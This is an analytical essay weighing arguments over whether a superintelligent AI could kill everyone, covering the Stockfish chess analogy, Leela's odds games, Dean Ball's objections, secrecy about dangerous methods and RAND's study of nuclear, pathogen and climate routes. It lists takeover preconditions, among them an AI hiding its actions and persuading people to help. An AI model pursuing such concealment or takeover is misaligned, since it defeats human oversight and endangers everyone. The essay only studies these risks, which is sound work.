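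The forecasters have a partial defence. Each of them saw only one version, so reading about the invasion may have alerted the second group to a cause the first had not considered. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, the same mistake the students made with the shorter fault trees. The students who judged Linda saw both answers, so they cannot use this defence.

If a listener had never thought of engineered pathogens, a story in which AI uses them to kill everyone is a good reason to reconsider how likely extinction is. But details such as which company the AI deceives and in which month people start to die are no reason to raise the estimate further. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully show that something is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is. One reason is that a scenario follows a plan through to success,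 while the same plan could fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

Talking about a danger can also make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence, because people judge an event more probable if they can easily imagine it. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the biologists who first warned that genetic engineering might create dangerous organisms. The biologists meant to raise a remote possibility, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and leaders in the field soon regretted speaking out.

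### Using this research on one's opponents

In his chapter, Yudkowsky applies the conjunction research to both sides. He warns that vivid scenarios make a danger seem more likely than it is, and that detailed reassurances can do the same for safety. If someone says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one of them could kill everyone, each additional reason is another thing that can go wrong. That criticism is fair when the reassurance needs all five reasons to hold, but more reasons make us safer if each would be enough to protect us on its own.

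He also describes a study in which business students said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance on a trip to Bangkok. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home but only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, which included that flight. Yudkowsky concludes that people may spend too much on defences against one vivid threat and too little on defences that would help against many. Governments can therefore act on the catch-all without knowing its exact probability. A plan for one pathogen would be useless against a method nobody has named, but emergency services and ways of noticing early that an AI is out of control might help against many methods.

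Proponents may be believing a story because it is a good one, as people did in the conjunction experiments, and critics may be forgetting what is not on the list, as people did in the fault-tree experiments. But none of these experiments was about human extinction, so we cannot use them to judge which mistake is larger in this dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that there was not yet any experimental research on how people think about existential risks. He also warned readers against accusing opponents of bias when they could be looking for factual errors, because an opponent's psychology does not matter if there are no factual errors.

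He gave one of his own forecasts as a bad example. He had once said there was a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and he now called this "complete gibberish" because he could not say where the numbers had come from. Anyone who gives unnamed methods a 90% chance should likewise be able to explain that number. The fault-tree experiments don't justify it, because they show only that people tend to guess too low for "something else". A proponent needs a separate reason to think that a superintelligence would succeed by methods people have failed to imagine.

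## Predicting defeat without predicting the method

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish to answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* A person playing against Stockfish can easily predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, because that would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has. Likewise, they expect that as AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

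The argument goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky could not predict the moves of the chess player Garry Kasparov. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and realised that in any position he would guess the same move for both men, the one that looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His beliefs about the two players still differed, because he expected Kasparov to win. Anyone can test that belief by waiting for the end of the game.

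Chess ratings turn such beliefs into numbers. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 points in 100 games. Somebody who has never seen a chessboard can make this prediction from the two ratings, and it would fail if the favourite scored only 60. A claim about who will win can therefore be precise, falsifiable and well supported even if the person making it has no idea how the winner will do it. This means a prediction of defeat can deserve belief before anyone describes the method, contrary to what some critics hold.

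### What confidence in Stockfish rests on

Chess ratings summarise games that people and programs have already played. A beginner who expects to lose to Stockfish is relying on this record, either directly or through Stockfish's reputation. Humanity has never competed against a superintelligence, so there are no equivalent ratings to compare.

Without a record of past contests, the argument can become true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish is better than us at "steering a chessboard" and that a superintelligence would be better at steering the world. If "better at steering" only means "more likely to get its way", then it is true by definition that the better steerer will probably get its way. The chess claim is informative because we can measure a player's strength in earlier games and use it to predict later ones. For AI, a proponent needs a measure of ability other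 than victory over humanity, and evidence that this ability leads to victory.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know, and both can see the whole board. Stockfish can examine millions of possible sequences of moves before it chooses one, and it is never mistaken about what a move does. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that a stronger player in effect knows more of the truths that follow from the rules. But many facts that would matter in a conflict with humanity do not follow from any rules we know. For example, an AI could not calculate from the laws of physics whether a particular general will obey a particular order.

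In some games, also, no amount of skill can beat an opponent who plays correctly. A careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against anyone, however intelligent. Chess has enough ways to win that the stronger player can nearly always find one. The chess argument is therefore a good reason to think that a superintelligence would find a winning method if there were many. It gives no reason to think that there are many, and whether there are was the first of Nielsen's two questions.

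### When the engine starts with fewer pieces

The two sides in chess start with equal forces, whereas an AI might start with no army, factories or hands. But a stronger chess player can give "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game. The results of these games indicate how far skill can make up for a weak position.

Until recently, chess engines lost to grandmasters when they started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four public matches between April 2020 and January 2022 in which the engine Komodo, or its successor, played with this handicap. The grandmasters won all four, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2. The volunteers behind the open-source engine Leela then trained a version specifically for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), it played grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at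 the same speed, also without a knight, and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Anyone who had concluded in 2022 that an extra knight would keep a grandmaster safe from losing would have been wrong within three years.

Leela has since played more than a million odds games on the website Lichess. The latest results against strong players come mainly from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported other results in the forum threads *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (both 2025). The ratings below use the international chess federation's scale, on which grandmasters are usually above 2500.

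| What Leela gives up | Fast games (a few minutes each) | Long games (an hour or more each) |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Beat Fabiano Caruana, then world number two, 8.5–0.5, and Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 | Lost to Joel Benjamin, who won two games, lost one and drew five; Kaufman now expects an even match with a player rated about 2600 |
| A rook | 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against players averaging 2166; even match at about 2400 |
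| Two knights | Lost convincingly to Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, in test games | One win, three draws and one loss, mostly against juniors |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Lost 20–14 to Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players; the next best titled player at the same time limit, international master Felix Xie, lost to it 32–25 | No match |
| A queen | Drew a match with Nakamura at about a minute per player; at slightly slower speeds, a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even | No match |

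The time limit matters almost as much as the missing piece. Leela scored 22 points from 31 long games at rook odds, a rating of 2321 by the Elo formula. In fast games with the same handicap, it performed at 2909. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that very fast games prove little because people blunder in them. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. But he said that strong players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

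One critic of the extinction argument calculated that playing without its queen would reduce a superhuman engine to a rating of about 1500, so any grandmaster would easily beat it. This was badly wrong for fast games but may be closer to the truth for slow ones. Kaufman, who is 78, says he usually loses to Leela at queen odds in fast games but usually wins when he has more time.

Fast games are probably the better comparison for an attack that ends before people can respond, and long games for a takeover that lasts years. In the long games, Leela still moved at fast-game speed, and only the humans had extra time. So a proponent who relies on a slow takeover has to allow for how much better people do when they have more time to think.

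Leela wins by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until the human overlooks something. Kaufman checked the rook-odds games from Jerusalem with Stockfish and found that no human had won with an accuracy score below 97%, and that some had lost with scores of 90% to 92%. A commenter in the thread with Whittington pointed out that a human who played well would always win with a queen against a knight, so Leela cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. A critic can therefore say that skill does not defeat a big enough advantage held by someone who uses it properly, though a proponent can reply that even masters with an extra rook often failed to use it properly.

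Leela's points include draws, so they overstate its success when compared with step four of the extinction argument, in which the AI kills everyone. An attack that leaves survivors is more like a draw than a win. Leela won 58% of the long games at rook odds and only one of its eight games against Benjamin.

Leela also had practice that an AI planning to attack humanity would lack. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman explains that each specialised version learned from between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically against networks that imitate human players. These versions were much stronger than the ordinary engine with its settings adjusted for odds. An AI could learn a lot about people from their writing and from talking to them, but it could not learn what works by fighting humanity 100,000 times.

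*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that public results may also overstate Leela's strength because people who start winning lose interest or choose a harder setting, while people who are losing keep trying. Players also tend to copy Leela's speed, which makes them play worse. The matches for prize money should be less affected by players quitting or changing the setting when they are ahead.

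The same post shows that a large enough handicap can outweigh superior skill. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela within nine games when it played without its bishops and knights. The reader thought Leela had too few pieces left to create complications, which made it possible to check each threat in turn, and that superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search.

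These games are good evidence against the common intuition that material advantages always beat intelligence, but they don't show how large an AI's handicap would be. The handicap of an AI confined to one company's computers might be like missing a knight or like missing nearly all its pieces. An AI that already ran armies and factories would have the material advantage itself.

### Ball's case that intelligence has limits

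In the essay that also contains the nanotechnology objection discussed earlier, Dean Ball argues that the world is much less like chess than proponents suppose. He first objects that their reasoning is circular. When someone doubts that AI could do some extraordinary thing, a proponent answers, in Ball's parody, "Well of course superintelligence will be able to do that," and then infers from this that governments must ban superintelligence. Ball concedes that hardly anyone says outright that it could "do anything", but he thinks many people are too willing to make vague claims about what it could do.

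One of Ball's examples is Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. Ball slightly overstates what Yudkowsky wrote. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the original 2008 passage, in which relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame and perhaps not the leading one. Thinking of a theory takes much less evidence than establishing it. But Yudkowsky cited no case of anything like this happening, so Ball's complaint about hand-waving still applies.

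Ball does not doubt that machines will become more intelligent than people, and he strongly suspects it will happen within a decade. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a smarter mind finds better patterns or needs less data to find them. He distinguishes this from knowledge. Aristotle, he says, was surely more intelligent than Ball but would do worse in a modern physics exam. Ball doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised in ancient Greece with Aristotle as its teacher, would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles.

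Ball next argues that nobody can predict some processes faster than they unfold, which the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Suppose a dry planet with mountains is about to acquire an atmosphere and rain, and you ask a superintelligence exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no calculation could give the answer in less than 50 years, so the superintelligence would have to wait. He adds that dealing with complex systems such as cells, ecosystems and economies often involves the same difficulty.

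People learn about such systems mostly by trying things. Scientists run experiments and entrepreneurs start companies, and both take time and often a lot of money. Ball expects AI to produce many more good predictions, but he thinks they are worth little until someone tests them, so he has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once.

Finally, much knowledge is not available to read. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has information that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish. It also has know-how that nobody could write down, because no single employee has all of it and it exists only in how employees work together. Ball takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

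Because of these limits, the need for capital, and the chance of running into human oversight, he thinks an AI that tried to take over the world would fail even without built-in safeguards.

### Whether being better than humans is enough

The main reply is that Ball has set the bar too high by requiring an AI to be all-knowing or all-powerful. To defeat humanity, it only has to outdo humans, who face the same limits on what they can know and do. One reader at Understanding AI made this point by noting that chaos theory applies to both humans and squirrels.

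This reply works well against the argument from rivers. Ball's prediction is impossible because it requires the exact position of all the water, which hardly any plan needs. Someone who wants a lake in a particular valley can build a dam. Similarly, Stockfish wins without calculating all of chess. Another reader quotes Gwern Branwen's remark that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape in milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place. However, those systems have sensors and magnets all around the gas. An AI could steer an economy or an army in the same way only if it already had comparable control over it, and critics are asking partly how it would get that control.

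The baby in ancient Greece is also a poor comparison for AI, which learns from much of what people have written. AI would begin with modern science and might soon have access to modern laboratories. Ball could still argue that any further discoveries would need experiments, but that argument applies mainly to routes that depend on new technology.

A reader who replied to Ball's essay argued that an AI would not need vastly superhuman foresight to take over. In *AI 2027*, the AI does it through bioweapons, ordinary politics and a great deal of factory-building. The reader pointed out that humans build the extremely complicated machines that print advanced computer chips, and run the rest of the economy, without being able to predict where rivers will go. To rule out a takeover, the reader concluded, Ball needs to argue that AI will stop improving before it can do all the work that people now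 do. The reader agreed with Ball that extinction would be unlikely in that case, largely because the AI could not keep itself running once people were gone.

If this reply succeeds, it also commits the reader to predicting danger only from an AI that can run a whole economy, which is a much later and more visible stage than a clever program on a server. The reader also suggested that Ball test his own view by listing specific jobs he thinks AI will never be able to do, and changing his mind as AI starts to do them.

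Another reader said that an AI would only have to seize power as a human dictator does, but a hundred times more effectively. Dictators do seize power without being all-knowing or all-powerful. But they need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and none has tried to kill those people along with everyone else. The comparison supports the idea that AI could take power more than the idea that it could exterminate us.

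A forum commenter objected more broadly that Ball's reasoning would equally show that humans cannot cause human extinction, and thought this was enough to reject the reasoning. But nobody has shown that humans can, and the RAND hypothesis described earlier would also be evidence that they can't.

Ball's argument is strongest against an AI that goes from today's knowledge to total victory almost at once, and much weaker against one that does everything human engineers, officials and soldiers do, only faster and in greater numbers. He can fairly say that nobody has shown such an AI would win, but the limits he describes would not stop it from being more capable than we are.

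### Thought and experiment

How much Ball's limits would hold back an AI depends on how much it can achieve by thinking and how much it has to learn by trial and error.

Suppose an AI found a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Finding it might mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, but anyone could check it with a short calculation.

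A result like that shows that AI can find things experts have overlooked. If experts looked for a method of killing everyone and found none, critics should therefore treat their failure as weaker evidence that no method exists. It would still be some evidence, and the counterexample is not evidence that a method exists, since many problems that experts fail to solve have no solution of the kind they are looking for.

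The result also would not conflict with anything Ball says about physical action. Everything in algebra follows from the definitions, as everything in chess follows from the rules, so an AI can learn whether an idea works without acting in the physical world. A wrong guess wastes only computing time and alerts nobody. An AI could not test a plan to attack humanity this way, and a failed attempt might lead people to shut the AI down.

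Outside mathematics, an AI would usually need experiments. Even if Ball is right that intelligence cannot replace them, better judgment might reduce how many an AI needs. For a programme in which each round of experiments depends on the last, roughly,

total time = number of rounds × time per round

Better judgment reduces the first factor. If an AI needed half as many rounds as the best human researchers, ten years of laboratory work would take five. That would be a remarkable gain, but far short of the overnight leap that Ball said would persuade him to support a ban. Doing ten years of work in one day would require a speedup of about 3,650 times. Some rounds cannot be skipped, however good the judgment, and intelligence does little to shorten the second factor when an experiment requires waiting for cells to grow.

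How much an AI could save would also depend on the field. AI research is unusually convenient for an AI because the experiments run on computers, produce numerical results and can be repeated exactly. In a biology laboratory, samples get contaminated and much of the skill is manual and unwritten, like the knowledge Ball described at TSMC. People would also try to stop the AI from finishing its work if they suspected an attack.

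## Withholding methods because they are dangerous

A proponent who declines to name a method may be claiming to know one that is too dangerous to share, or may be claiming that no human could know the method an AI would use. The comparison with Stockfish supports only the second claim, because a beginner who expects to lose to the chess engine does not claim to know its winning moves.

Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it", according to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). Taylor was claiming to know the design himself, and his career designing bombs was evidence that he did. A colleague with the right security clearance could also have asked to see the design and looked for faults.

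A speaker's expertise does much less to support the claim that no human could know the method, and colleagues can't inspect a method the speaker doesn't have. Supporting that claim would require evidence that AI finds things experts have missed, and that enough methods exist for it to find one.

A proponent can consistently claim to know one method and expect a superintelligence to find a better one, as Yudkowsky did with his lower bound. It becomes a problem if they switch between the two claims to avoid a test. Suppose a proponent hints at secret methods, but when a critic offers to arrange a confidential review, answers that the real method would be beyond any human. This avoids a review that might have shown that the proponent had nothing. Or suppose a critic asks why anyone should believe in unimaginable methods, and the proponent replies that the ones they already know are frightening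 enough. The proponent is then using secret methods that nobody has checked to support the claim about unimaginable ones. A critic can prevent this by asking early on whether the proponent has a method, yes or no.

Some people have no method to withhold because they have decided not to look for one. Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* advises newcomers to the field not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. Someone who follows this advice is behaving responsibly but has no hidden evidence, and listeners should not assume otherwise.

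### Nielsen's three persuasion paradoxes

In the 2023 notes where he introduced the idea of recipes for ruin, Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about whether superintelligence threatens human survival.

One reason to withhold methods is that a convincing, detailed account of how everyone could die would be dangerous. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be a much better argument than saying that an AI might invent one, but they would also tell readers how to build it. Even showing that one step is easier than people had thought adds to the danger. Nielsen compares this to your boss asking you to make the case for firing you, when you would have good reason to argue badly.

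A convincing warning also changes what people do. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. If they had held back, there would have been no disaster, and the warning might have looked foolish. This makes a warning hard to confirm afterwards, but evidence can still support it beforehand. For example, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer because scientists had measured the damage to it.

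If a human can describe a pathway to extinction in detail, it does not take a superhuman mind to think of it. Such a pathway may therefore show that people are dangerous without showing what a superintelligence would add. A superintelligence could still add the ability to carry out the plan, which can be far harder than describing it. For example, anyone can suggest winning a war by reading all the enemy's messages, but few people could intercept and decrypt them.

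Nielsen thinks the paradoxes obstruct good arguments on both sides, whether the danger is real or "total baloney". A critic who explains which obstacle would stop a method tells an attacker what to overcome. A convincing reassurance might make people careless. Critics can examine only the methods that humans can describe, although they can still argue from general limits such as the laws of physics, which even a superintelligence could not break.

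He once heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He understands the frustration but calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

Nielsen may well be right about what people should publish, but that doesn't settle what their listeners should believe. If proponents would stay quiet whether or not they had a method, their silence is no evidence either way. So the danger of publishing is a good answer to "you would have told us by now", but it does not replace the missing argument.

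### What outsiders cannot check

People who study biological risk have already had this dispute. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) writes that he struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat was. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on preventing human extinction. High-ranking members, including some who worked in biosecurity, told him that the details were an information hazard, meaning that sharing them could be dangerous. He suggested that they ask a government health agency, or even the CIA, to evaluate their concerns independently, and they refused. One member told him that they understood why he could not believe them.

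Thorstad therefore examined the arguments that were public. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Ord's evidence included laboratory accidents, the Soviet biological weapons programme and a Japanese cult that had attacked people with nerve gas. Thorstad found nothing in it to show that anyone would be able to make a pathogen that could end civilisation. He also complained that Ord described the size of the Soviet programme but not how far it fell short of producing a useful weapon.

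One reader replied that Ord's estimate covers the years to 2100, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about the biology of 2085. That is true, but Ord still needs an argument for 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 3,000. Another reply was that Thorstad could rebut only the arguments he could see. A commenter on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* found one of Thorstad's posts disappointing, but added that people in the commenter's own group also dismissed biological risk, because they had no access to the scenarios that worry specialists. If the best arguments are secret, rebutting the public ones does not refute them, but outsiders then have no reason to accept Ord's estimate.

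Bakerlee and Alexanian make the best case for secrecy. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, and so raise the risk from that design by half. They write that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That is correct only if the design has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it accounts for 5% of a total risk of 10%, publishing it adds a quarter of a percentage point. Even that increase would be far too large to justify publishing the design to win an argument.

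They also point out that it is hard to know whom to trust, which is an objection to Thorstad's suggestion of a confidential review. One of their examples is Aldrich Ames, who passed the CIA's vetting and then spied for the Soviet Union. But they accept that it will sometimes be right to tell a few people who could develop defences, so their guidance does not justify refusing every review.

They agree with critics that this caution is "awful" for people's ability to work out what is true. The post on infohazard governance, written by someone who works in biosecurity, describes some of the effects. Junior researchers defer to senior ones without knowing their reasons, and advocates cannot fully explain the policies they recommend. For example, stockpiling high-grade respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, and a government would reasonably want to know why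 it should spend that much. One commenter replied that advocates can justify most such policies by pointing to natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, without mentioning engineered weapons.

### How much an undisclosed method is worth

Suppose that 1,000 specialists have thought about how an AI could kill everyone, and that 50 of them know a method that would work. Half of those 50 say they know one but refuse to describe it, and the other half say nothing. Of the 950 who have no working method, 10% make the same claim as the first group. Some wrongly believe their method would work, some are exaggerating, and some want to end an argument. That makes 25 true claims and 95 false ones, so the chance that any one of these claims is true is 25 in 120, or about 21%.

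In general,

new odds = old odds × P(announcement | working method) / P(announcement | no working method)

The result depends heavily on how often people would make the announcement without having a method:

| Specialists without a method who would claim one | Chance that an announcement is true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 5%, the same as before the announcement |

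The top of the fraction cannot exceed 1. So if 10% of people without a method would claim to have one, an announcement can multiply the odds by at most ten, however good the secret method is. A published method has no such limit, because readers can judge it directly instead of relying on the person who proposed it.

Listeners have to trust the speaker's competence as well as their honesty. A sincere expert can be wrong about whether a method would work, and secrecy keeps other people from examining it, which is how such errors are usually found. The blogger bhauth could find faults in Yudkowsky's argument about diamond and bone only because Yudkowsky had published it.

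A second specialist who independently makes the same claim would raise the chance from 21% to about 57%, but one who only repeats the first would not raise it at all. This matters in a small community where many people learned about the danger from one another.

Listeners should also ask whether the secret method could kill everyone, as the extinction argument requires. A specialist may be telling the truth about knowing a way to kill millions of people, even if it would leave survivors. Another commenter on the post about infohazard governance thought it fairly difficult to argue that biological hazards could be existential rather than catastrophic.

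### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not describe the discoveries. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not say which encryption methods it affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

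Anthropic and OpenAI then said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

Outsiders have good reason to believe this claim without seeing the discoveries. The two companies are rivals, and a mistake at one would not explain a similar result at the other. Both will also now replace their own encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years later, which companies seldom do over a weakness they have invented. Whitehouse's word adds less than it might seem to, because his agency learned of the discovery from its American partner.

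Cryptographers trust the NSA's word less because it has misled them before. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency put a backdoor, or hidden weakness, into a random number generator. Cryptographers therefore also suspected the unexplained "seed" numbers that the NSA had supplied for other encryption standards. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that these seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) wrote his own program to confirm this, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The NSA's secrecy about the seeds was probably innocent.

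Outsiders could also check some things about the December discoveries. On the day of the announcement, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new guidance with its standing recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. That claim is not in the guidance, and he may be wrong, but other engineers can follow his reasoning. They can also look for the weaknesses themselves, because the mathematics is public, and anyone who found a practical attack could demonstrate it harmlessly on a test key.

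Some of the people who said that AI had broken encryption had no evidence for it. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were sitting on "bombshells". Many people will repeat a rumour like that without evidence, so hearing it again should hardly change anyone's mind, even if it turns out to be partly true.

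In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) thinks the secrecy has gone too far. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised not to reveal them, and would lose access to further information if they broke that promise. Everyone else has to plan from "breadcrumbs", and he fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption and cause outages. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

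In March 2026, Google researchers announced that they had designed quantum circuits (programs for quantum computers) that could break a common kind of encryption with a much smaller machine than experts had expected. No such machine exists yet. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google kept the circuits secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it.

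Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's software to produce a false proof of an even better result, according to its post *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood. Other researchers had matched and improved the secret circuits within about two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Other ideas take much longer to reappear. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did.

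A proponent could not give a proof like Google's that a method would kill everyone. Google's proof concerns a calculation, but whether a method would leave survivors depends on how diseases spread and how people and governments respond. No one could demonstrate the method on a test case either. A proponent could still offer the kinds of evidence that supported the claims about encryption weaknesses. Separate teams could reach the same conclusion, named independent experts could examine it in private and publish their verdict, and people who believed it could take burdensome precautions. Without any of this evidence, the claim that a secret extinction method exists deserves much less belief than the claims about encryption weaknesses do.

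### Naming a route without its steps

Proponents can often discuss a way AI could kill us without explaining how to carry it out. Bakerlee and Alexanian allow discussion groups to imagine a virus as contagious as measles that kills 99% of the people it infects, as long as nobody speculates about the biology. They call this a "black box" example.

Treating the creation of such a virus as a black box separates whether anyone could make it from whether it would kill everyone. Answering the first question may require dangerous details, but people can discuss much of the second openly, including how soon governments would notice, which communities could isolate themselves, and whether the survivors could feed themselves. RAND's researchers have shown that it is possible to examine several routes to extinction publicly.

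In his 2025 essay, Nielsen similarly describes an engineered virus only by its effects. He then answers sceptics who say that AI companies would train their models to refuse to help, or that governments would control the laboratory equipment. Readers can judge his answers without learning how to make a virus. The killer in his scenario is a human, a doomsday cult member who asks an AI for help, but a proponent could discuss an AI with its own goals in the same way.

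A proponent who does not describe a method can claim that it does anything. For example, a proponent who imagines a virus that infects everyone unnoticed and then kills them all has assumed the conclusion. Critics can accept the example for the sake of argument, but they should still ask for evidence that such a virus is possible.

Even a vague remark can be dangerous. According to a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, the group became interested in biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Taylor's remark about a simple bomb led at least two people to work out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, though as far as anyone knows nobody has built one. Naming pathogens, nuclear war or nanotechnology adds little danger, because they are already well known as possible threats. An expert who announces an easy new method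 may do more harm, because others then know there is something to look for. Proponents who take information hazards seriously therefore have a reason not to hint at secret methods.

Proponents who withhold dangerous methods can still answer most of what critics ask. Marcus, for example, wanted to know how machines would win a war against humanity. A proponent can discuss how an AI would recruit people to work for it, how it would keep its power stations running after humans were dead, and why nobody would survive in remote places, without revealing how to build a weapon.

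## What has been tested and what could count as evidence

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, has studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project although he considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers, and he describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one.

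They asked only whether an AI could kill us, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis concerned the death of every human being, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors would not refute it. They therefore examined steps three and four of the extinction argument and set aside step two.

### RAND's three routes

Vermeer's team chose three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They considered how much harm each could do and what an AI would need in order to cause it.

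They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. This conclusion hardly depends on how intelligent the AI is, because it rests on what the existing warheads could do if all were launched. Critics can therefore rebut some routes to extinction without guessing what a superintelligence would think of.

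Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would therefore have to leave fewer than about one survivor for every two or three million people. His team thought pathogens might come close, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way. In the full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers write that they could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

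Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. But the team found that deliberately releasing large quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

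This finding weakens critics' best general argument, which is that humans are too adaptable and scattered for any method to wipe out. Living in many places would not save people if nowhere on Earth were habitable.

The finding helps proponents less than it might seem to. It suggests that the answer to Nielsen's first question, whether a recipe for ruin exists, may be yes, although this recipe would cost far more than a teenager could afford. It does not show that an AI could carry the recipe out. For that, the team thought an AI would need four things, whichever route it took:

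- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four preconditions would fail. If he is right, evidence against any one of them makes all three routes less likely. People can also look for most of them long before an attack. For example, anyone can see whether robots can run a power station by themselves, and researchers already test whether AI models deceive people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

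An AI could aim to cause extinction without hating anyone, since killing everyone could be a step toward some other goal. But a few thousand people on remote islands would hardly be an obstacle to an AI that controlled the rest of the world. A proponent of the extinction argument has to explain why the AI would hunt them down, or why it would eventually make the islands uninhabitable.

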